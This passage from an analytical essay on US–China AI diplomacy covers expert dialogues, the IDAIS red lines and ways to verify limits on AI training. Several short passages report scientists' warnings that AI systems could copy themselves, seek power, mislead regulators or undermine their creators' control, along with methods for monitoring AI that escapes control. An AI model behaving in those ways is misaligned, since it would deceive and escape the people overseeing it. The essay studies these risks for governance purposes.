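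China therefore probably had no fundamental objection to the nuclear passage. Its Foreign Ministry gave no reason for holding back. Fox News reported that a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred reporters to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023. Beijing may have preferred its own text to one it had not led. It may also have held back because of Russia, which the organizers had not invited. Sullivan has said that Beijing was reluctant to differ from Moscow on this subject. China soon granted the United States directly what it had refused in a large forum, which counts against the view that it avoids bilateral commitments on principle.

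### Military–civil fusion and secrecy

Two standing features of the Chinese system might have made agreement difficult even in calm periods. One is military–civil fusion, which makes a Chinese promise about civilian AI hard to interpret because the army may have access to the same laboratory. Beijing called the balloon a civilian airship, for example, while a State Department official said its manufacturer had a direct relationship with the Chinese army.

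The United States doesn't fully separate civilian and military AI work either, since companies such as Palantir and Scale AI sell AI to the Pentagon. This overlap is a serious obstacle to limits on what each country builds, but not to regular talks or an incident channel.

The other feature is secrecy. Kulacki reports that after the nuclear talks of November 2023, a senior American official complained that Washington had learned nothing new. But the weaker side in an arms competition usually has more reason to hide its arsenal. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An enemy that knew exactly where China's warheads were might hope to destroy them in a first strike.

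The secrecy about AI models is partly American. Many Chinese companies let anyone download and test their models. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to Claude Mythos, Semafor reported, citing The New York Times. Anthropic had good reason to keep such a model from a rival government, but its refusal meant that Chinese officials had to rely on American descriptions of the model that had brought AI back onto the agenda. However, testing a downloadable Chinese model doesn't show what the Chinese army does with it.

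### Accusations of hacking and copying

American officials also doubt that a government which breaks into their networks would keep a promise about AI. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the systems of American energy, water and transport operators and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, an AI agreement would have to cover this kind of target.

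The accusations of copying are newer. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the charge groundless. If the charge is true, Washington has reason to be careful about what it shares in any exchange on testing, because details of how a company tests its best model could help a competitor.

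Yet neither set of accusations stopped the talks. American officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva three months after the Volt Typhoon warning. Bessent proposed the AI alert system to Beijing twelve days after the distillation accusation. AsiaOne reported that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi did not discuss a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy and the former head of Nvidia in November. Washington evidently did not require good Chinese behaviour before talking, though it might require it for a deal that relied on trust.

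### The terms that Chinese experts name

China would rather settle the general rules for AI at the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority, or in the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025. China has been gathering support, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). An American negotiator could see the preference for multilateral bodies as a way to avoid commitments to Washington. The Fudan paper instead describes a division of labour in which the two governments deal directly with crises, misuse and military risks, and leave broader governance to those bodies.

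Their colleague Cai Cuihong has set out the most specific terms. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, published them in the state newspaper China Daily while Trump was in Beijing. She named three conditions:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would exchange information on incidents, on methods for evaluating models and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
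- **Boundaries.** Cooperation would cover only high-risk matters, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command.
- **Openness.** The rules for AI must not become the business of a few technological powers, and developing countries must have a part in making them.

She also said China would refuse to be "folded passively" into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

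Cai does not speak for the government, and an article in a state newspaper during a summit was partly meant for American readers. But the governments' agreement four months later fits her first two conditions well. Besides the incident channel, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Her conditions are much weaker evidence of Beijing's position in 2023 or 2024, when Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern.

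### Refusing any agreement and refusing Washington's terms

China was willing to agree to some things, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons and joined the dialogue of 2026. This reply would defeat the foreclosure argument outright only if China had been unwilling to agree to anything, not just to terms set by Washington.

The second claim is closer to the truth but too broad, because Beijing has accepted American proposals. Washington had committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons two years before Lima, and it proposed the AI alert system while refusing to discuss the chip controls that Beijing wanted to reopen. Both proposals placed the same light obligation on each side. China has resisted terms that would constrain it more than the United States. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)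 quotes an example that Trump gave Fox News in November 2026. He said that when Chinese officials are asked to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will cut his own by 2,000. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and Beijing could see a limit on frontier AI in much the same way.

A different American offer might therefore have made some agreements possible earlier. Race framing could have discouraged Washington from making such an offer, because equal terms are hard to defend to people who expect to win. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

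The suspensions of 2022 and 2024 support a third claim, that Beijing will sign some agreements but may stop carrying them out when it is angry about something else. Chinese officials have a similar worry about the United States. In May 2026, a working group at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP 2026) judged that Beijing was unlikely to offer enough for a major deal with Trump because it expected Washington to return to competition eventually. American race talk may have strengthened that expectation, but the chip controls and Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal would have done so too. Taiwan remains the most likely cause of another suspension. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan if it wanted to avoid major setbacks.

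## What unofficial dialogues agreed and whether governments followed

Beijing broke off several kinds of official talks between 2022 and 2024, but Chinese and American experts kept meeting unofficially. One group had held 14 rounds on AI and security by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Other experts called for much stricter limits on AI than their governments have accepted. Critics of the race framing can cite these calls as evidence that an agreement was possible without it. But experts can agree on limits that no government would have accepted, even without the race framing.

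### How Track II works

A university or research institute on each side usually convenes Track II talks, and foundations often pay for them. Concordia AI has counted 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Neither government has to answer for what the participants say. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one of the dialogues, calls this "total deniability" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He adds that officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion, so they rely on outsiders to work out options, and the officials then adopt some or walk away.

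Retired officials often carry the ideas into government. Fu Ying, who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in the early years of its dialogue with the Brookings Institution, is a former vice foreign minister. Colin Kahl, who later led the American team, had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden. Such people have contacts in government, but their private conversations leave no public record, so the influence of Track II is hard to prove. Governments also have reason to be wary of the talks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants may reveal what their country's AI can do.

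### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Talk of a race helped start this dialogue. Chris Meserole, one of its founders, recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the arms race metaphor was "really live" in about 2018. He and his colleagues feared that two countries building up AI without talking to each other could end up in a conflict neither wanted. The teams first met in Beijing in October 2019, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

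The participants published nothing for more than a year. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail, which Meserole considers some of the most valuable work they did. If a government thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures and will rush ahead, it has a reason to cut corners too. The memos weakened that reason by showing that the other side's experts knew the dangers. Later, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games about AI accidents that either country could have caused, and put Chinese and American players on the same team.

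Fu and Allen published the first results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. The two teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war, that humans should oversee or control them, and that the talks should continue. The Chinese side also proposed a five-step scale of autonomy for weapons, from semi-automated to fully automated. In 2024 the teams began to publish a glossary, which compared the two governments' own definitions without trying to reconcile them (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*).

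### AI companies in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions in Geneva. The Financial Times later revealed the meetings, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarizes its report. DailyAI reports that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, arranged the meetings. The organizers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, so the three governments at least tolerated the contact.

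No joint text is publicly known. Participants told the newspaper that they had discussed the risks and how to encourage investment in safety research, and one thought that international standards would be impossible unless these companies and institutions agreed. Anthropic's desire to win did not stop it from discussing safety with Chinese experts. It took part a year before its head, Dario Amodei, proposed that democracies build a decisive lead over their adversaries.

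### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced much more ambitious texts. Four computer scientists started the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

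The most specific limits come from the Beijing meeting of March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wanted no AI system to be able to do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
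- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The table's other entries come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and the lists of names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

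| Meeting | Main demands | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a set capability; outside audits; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety | The four founders, Max Tegmark, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The five red lines; registration of large training runs; access to world markets only where national rules meet a global standard | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the head of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research |
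| Venice, September 2024 | Incident reporting and joint emergency plans; proof of safety before developers deploy the most capable models; research on verification | Former Irish president Mary Robinson, Zhipu's chief scientist, an Anthropic researcher |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety testing and monitoring by developers; red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify; research on systems that are safe by design | Hinton, Fu Ying, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dan Hendrycks, two staff of a Chinese state think tank |
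| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; stronger safeguards on frontier models | The four founders |

The scientists' warnings became more urgent. At Ditchley they warned of a danger to human existence in the coming decades. In Shanghai they wrote that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. In London they predicted that within a year, attackers with little skill would have some of a state's hacking abilities.

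People who disagreed about the race could evidently sign the same text on safety. The Shanghai signatories included Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race framing, and Hendrycks, an adviser to Scale AI, the company whose former head had told Trump to win the "AI War".

The organizers report that after the Beijing meeting the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, and that the officials were enthusiastic. In July 2025 Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The official accounts of those meetings do not mention which risks he and the officials discussed.

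The dialogues' effect on Chinese technical work is a little easier to see. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement. Two of the lab's researchers signed the Venice statement, which included a call for similar early-warning thresholds. In July 2025 the lab helped host the Shanghai meeting and, within days, released its own framework with yellow and red lines. The overlap in people and timing suggests that the dialogues helped advance the idea, though Western companies were already using thresholds and Zhou could have borrowed from them.

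### Three security specialists in China

In April 2026, three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, had served twice on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall had been the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Karson Elmgren had worked at OpenAI, RAND and CSET, the think tank whose researchers helped design the chip controls.

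Kelly, Beall and Elmgren spoke at two conferences and met researchers, officials and company representatives in private. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that AI is escaping control. Elmgren discussed ways to monitor systems too complex for humans to supervise alone, including with the help of other AI. Beall argued for restraint on philosophical grounds, drawing on both Confucian and Western thought. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the three wrote that common cause with China on such risks "is not a concession" and that they had found a basis for structured dialogue.

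Their trip shows that some people from security-oriented institutions pressed for engagement, so critics cannot treat such researchers as if they all agreed. But the three travelled two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, when engagement was becoming respectable. While they were in China, the press reported that Senator Steve Daines would lead a bipartisan delegation to the same two cities. Allen's 2019 work is better evidence that some Americans with security backgrounds wanted to talk with China while the race framing was spreading.

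### Human control over nuclear weapons, from experts to presidents

The principle that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons appears in both unofficial and official texts. Fu and Allen did not list it among the points agreed by 2020, although the teams already wanted human oversight of AI weapons in general. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to it in a paper for the United Nations. Their commitment went further than the later Lima statement because it covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

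Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that by November 2023 China was showing signs of interest in discussing AI risk. The Woodside summit that month produced no formal talks on it, and Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. In spring 2024, shortly before the official talks in Geneva, Brookings published the two teams' "common understanding" that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima that November.

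The documents show that experts from both countries had agreed on the principle at least six months before the presidents did, but not that the presidents got it from the experts. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork, but Brookings ran the American side and has an interest in claiming credit. Kahl said only that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud to see the presidents endorse it.

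Washington did not need the idea, and Sullivan was negotiating with Beijing before Brookings published anything about it. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, which had long resisted a public commitment (Nover 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). Someone like Fu Ying could have told officials there that American experts took the principle seriously and that endorsing it would be safe. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests only on the order of events and the participants' own accounts.

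### How far the experts spoke for anyone else

The participants in these dialogues are not a random sample of experts, because people who think AI will never escape human control are unlikely to attend a three-day meeting in Venice to draft a statement on that risk. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which was about military AI, included some doubters. One of them, Lu Chuanying, said in January 2025 that he did not believe current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao Qian, who has taken part since the beginning, described a fierce debate within China about whether AGI was near. Yao and the other Chinese signatories of the red lines represent one side of that debate.

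Chinese participants need their government's tolerance, so their signatures are some evidence of what Beijing will accept. The two think tank staff who signed in Shanghai work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body, so Beijing probably had no strong objection to the words "global verifiable red lines". Letting employees sign does not mean Beijing would accept inspectors. An American signature is even weaker evidence of what Washington would accept, because a Berkeley professor can sign without anyone's permission.

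To compare Track II participants with people who have negotiated for a government, Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, while the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The sample was tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result is a reason not to treat a joint statement by scientists as a draft treaty.

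Participants' accounts give some support to two claims, that rivalry kept governments from following the experts and that governments lacked interest. Xiao said that tension between the two countries had limited what her dialogue achieved and that new sanctions made the talks harder. She objected to measures rather than rhetoric, though the race framing may have contributed to some of those measures. She also said that academics had to go ahead because governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly.

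Ryan Hass, a former White House official who helps run the American side of the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, calls the official meeting in Geneva "shambolic" and blames poor preparation. By the time of that meeting, the two teams had met nine times, and Brookings had just published a list of topics for officials, including AI-enabled attacks on power grids and the release of dangerous pathogens. Five years of unofficial talks had not led the two governments to agree on the subject of their first meeting.

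The two governments have since adopted some of the less demanding proposals. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in September 2024, and Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel two years later. That delay is consistent with the weak version of the foreclosure argument, but a lack of interest would explain it equally well, since Trump's officials had dismissed the risks until Mythos alarmed the Treasury. Neither government has adopted the more demanding proposals, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety or letting an international audit decide who may sell abroad. A Chinese official who thought AGI was remote, or an American official who thought regulation was harmful, would have had enough reason to reject those proposals without considering a race.

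## Whether agreements failed because they could not be verified

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for research on verification, and participants at the Shanghai meeting a year later called for red lines that others could verify. The methods needed for verification did not yet exist. This suggests that neither government would have signed an agreement to limit AI development, however officials described the competition, because neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

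Difficulty with verification can explain the failure of some agreements better than others. An agreement needs verification only if one side could gain by secretly breaking it and the other would lose by being the only one to comply.

### What each level of agreement requires

Regular talks need almost no verification, since each government can see whether the other attends and loses little if the other misleads it about safety tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still lists verification among the concerns that could disrupt such talks. The Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities in models. Each could use what it learned even if the other did nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude any bargain in which one side adopts a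 precaution only because the other does.

A shared statement needs no verification if both sides would do what it says anyway, as with the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

An incident channel needs some verification. Lim and Kok report that the September 2026 proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. Governments are especially secretive about such incidents. If Washington blamed a faulty AI agent for a blackout in China, Beijing would want to see the agent's instructions and activity logs, and proof that its operators had cut it off. Washington might hesitate to share these because they could reveal weaknesses in American systems. But Beijing could check part of the story by examining its own computers, and even a warning it only half believed would be more useful than none.

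Limits on training need a lot of verification, because a government that respects a limit while its rival secretly exceeds it may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) says inspectors must establish both that the chips they know about did only what their owners declared and that nobody has a large stock of chips they don't know about.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

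The simplest tool is a register of AI chips. Factories would give each chip a serial number, sellers would report every transfer, and inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are at their registered locations. This is practical because few companies can make the necessary parts and equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks 20 mechanisms by readiness, lists chip registers among those that governments could introduce soon.

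The main weakness of a chip register is that it would miss some of the chips companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A register would also need China's chip factories to cooperate.

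Inspecting data centres begins with each government declaring its large sites. Satellites then look for undeclared sites, while inspectors enter the declared ones to check serial numbers, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that idle chips stay switched off. Most of this needs no new technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground, so images are a useful check even when owners publish their plans. But neither satellites nor inspectors walking past the racks can see what the chips are computing, so they can't distinguish a data centre training a model to design medicines from one training a model to break into banks.

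### Checking the records of a training run

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out what the chips have done. The plan in Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model, works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. This consists of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
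2. The firmware computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that in practice no other weights would produce, and stores it where the owner can't alter it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one.
5. Inspectors and owner jointly test whether that transcript would really have produced those weights. If it would, it shows how much computing power the run used and whether the run broke any rule.

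Inspectors need to check only a small sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 230 chips at random, the chance that they find none of the chips used for the run is 0.99^230, or about 10 per cent, so they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the company's chips.

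Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could police a limit of 10^25 operations across 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

The weak point is the transcript, which a clever cheat might forge well enough to pass inspection. Inspectors can repeat only parts of a training run, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists proof of training among methods that still need research and development. Shavit also acknowledged that firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other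 heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Hardware that reports its own use

A chip could also count its operations and report the total, or be built not to run without a licence. This would make many inspections unnecessary, but the chip's owner could spend months trying to defeat the counter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, concedes that today's chips are probably not secure against a determined government. Buyers also fear that the manufacturer has hidden a back door. Chinese regulators questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, even though nobody was asking for the chip to report to foreign inspectors.

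Baker and colleagues therefore also propose external devices that both governments would examine beforehand. Taps on the cables between chips could show whether the data passing through matches the declared work, and power meters could show whether a data centre did more work than its owner declared. Some versions would work with existing chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design, in which inspectors randomly sample records that the owner has committed to in advance and so can't rewrite later.

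None of these tools is ready for use in a treaty. On-chip counters still need research and development, and Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress, cheaters could get around both the built-in features and the external devices. Even a perfect counter would measure only total operations, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this total reveals little about whether a developer obeyed other rules, such as a ban on certain uses.

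Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need the least preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require major investment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart write that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but they think more physical access to data centres can often replace them. Governments would still have to agree to that access.

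### How large a hidden site must be

Every method except spying and whistleblowing works best on chips that inspectors know about. A cheat could therefore build a secret data centre, and the size it would need can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

A training run at a ceiling of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so the run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, chip-seconds. The table shows how long the run would take at sites of different sizes. The power needs and the signs visible from outside come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the largest site's power figure, which is scaled up from theirs.

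| Chips at the site | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

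A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need most of a year to reach the ceiling. In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding an undisguised 10,000-chip site in time, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A cheat with 1,000 chips would be much harder to find but would need eight years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

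Better algorithms weaken this check because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it to a tenth, the ceiling must fall to 10^25 to keep out the same models, and a site with 1,000 chips and unremarkable cooling can exceed it in 290 days. The draft treaty of 2025 would set its ceiling at 10^24, which 100 chips in a container could exceed in 290 days. This helps explain why the draft would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

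Spreading the work across sites has a similar effect. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 290 days if they lost no time exchanging data, and none would look unusual from above. In practice the run would take longer, because ordinary networks are far slower than the links inside a data centre. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that training over such networks may be more advanced than many researchers realize. But the large public run it cites from 2025 trained a model with 7.5 billion weights, which is small for a frontier model.

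A training limit near the frontier is much easier to verify than a low one, but it becomes harder to verify the longer it stays in place, so a treaty would have to update it over time.

### The trade-off between monitoring and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), argues that rivals rarely limit their weapons because the monitoring required would reveal too much. According to the paper, fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, since a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look. But if the least monitoring that would deter cheating also makes the monitored state easier to attack or coerce, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one.

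Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing gains 10 by secretly exceeding a limit on training if nobody notices, and loses 20 if Washington finds out. Beijing would gain on average by cheating unless the chance of detection were more than one in three. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 6 to Beijing, but inspections reliable enough to exceed that chance would reveal secrets worth 8. Beijing would then refuse to sign, as would Washington in its place. If a less intrusive but equally reliable method cut the loss from 8 to 4, both could sign.

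Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had little to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit battleships, which they could count by espionage alone. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from a distance.

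Like battleships, the largest data centres are very hard to hide. Two governments could probably verify a limit on the number of 100-megawatt sites without sending inspectors, but such a limit would restrict ordinary computing along with dangerous training. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb competition in a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

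To identify dangerous training, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing, which could also expose model weights, training methods and, in some data centres, military or intelligence work. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model immediately, and a competitor could use the training methods to catch up. The US government already accuses Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models through their public answers, so it would probably not welcome Chinese inspectors into the data centres that house those models. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and might not want to reveal the exact number.

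This weakens Scher and Thiergart's hope that physical access can make up for missing technology. Access may work technically, but Coe and Vaynman would expect rivals to refuse it. Shavit's fingerprints and the external devices are promising because they could let an inspector confirm a fact without seeing the secret behind it. If they worked against skilled attackers, AI training might be easier to monitor than many weapons. Until then, the methods governments could use soonest either expose too many secrets or miss too many violations.

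### Whether distrust made the problem worse

Critics of the race framing can reply that how much verification a government demands depends partly on what it believes. In the invented example, Beijing gained 10 by cheating successfully, and a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter it. Suppose officials in Washington believe that the winner will dominate the world for good, so that successful cheating would be worth 100. Deterrence would then require a chance of detection above five in six. The race framing would have made an adequate inspection system inadequate without any change in the technology.

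Distrust also makes states less willing to accept monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists tension between nations among the factors that could determine whether they accept invasive measures. So the race framing could lead Washington to demand more monitoring while making both sides less willing to allow it.

This is a good argument, but it has limits. If AI really can give one side a decisive strategic advantage, officials are right to demand a high standard of verification, and they demand it because of the technology, not how people describe it. Much of the distrust also predates the race framing. Someone who wants America to win may still favour limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls, wants the new dialogue to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

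The critics also argue that governments in a race have little reason to pay for research on verification. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed funding and pilot programmes among the unmet needs. They also wrote that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be backing away from stricter rules on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind, which removed one reason to develop monitoring tools at home. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, then advised the government to use the dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

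*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, appeared only on 24 November 2026. It discusses research on verification tools that both sides could trust. One co-author is Ó hÉigeartaigh, and another is Lu Chuanying, who in early 2025 did not expect current methods to lead to AGI. The US and Chinese governments could have commissioned such work in 2023, when Shavit's design was already public. The race framing is one possible reason they didn't. Another is that few officials in either government then thought AI was dangerous enough to need limits, so neither government had a use for tools to verify them.

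### Which missing agreements this explains

The lack of verification was probably enough to rule out a strict ceiling on training in 2023 and 2024. Shavit's system had not been built, and the alternative was for each country to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories. Better relations would have made access easier, but the two countries still could not have built working hardware in a year.

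Verification may not be what stopped the two governments. Neither government's account of the Geneva meeting mentions limits on training, so they never got as far as arguing about inspectors. Officials may have avoided the subject because they knew they could not check compliance, but they have published nothing to confirm this. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that asking how to enforce a deal makes sense only once both rivals are seriously open to one.

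In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), called for democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). An offer to slow down together is unlikely to reach technical talks if it comes with a request to cut off the other side's chips.

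A promise to test models before release is easier to check than a ceiling, though checking would be easier for the US than for China. American researchers could repeat the tests on any Chinese model they can download, while Beijing would have to rely on reports from the leading American companies or their evaluators. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could make such reports more credible, but Beijing might not trust evaluators who were given access by an American company. Verification problems could therefore have made such an agreement lopsided, but would not necessarily have prevented it.

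The difficulty of verification explains almost nothing about the failure to reach agreements that needed no inspectors. Without any way to check on each other, the two governments could still have held a second round of talks in the autumn of 2024, exchanged methods for testing models, or agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their failure to do so must have come from the American election, the dispute over chips, the Trump administration's early indifference to AI risk, or the race framing itself.

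## Whether rivals can agree while they race

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow signed agreements on emergencies, nuclear tests, warships and missiles while calling each other mortal enemies. This counts against the strong version of the foreclosure argument, that race framing is enough on its own to rule out agreement. The events of 2026 are a more direct test because they involve AI and the US and Chinese governments.

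### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

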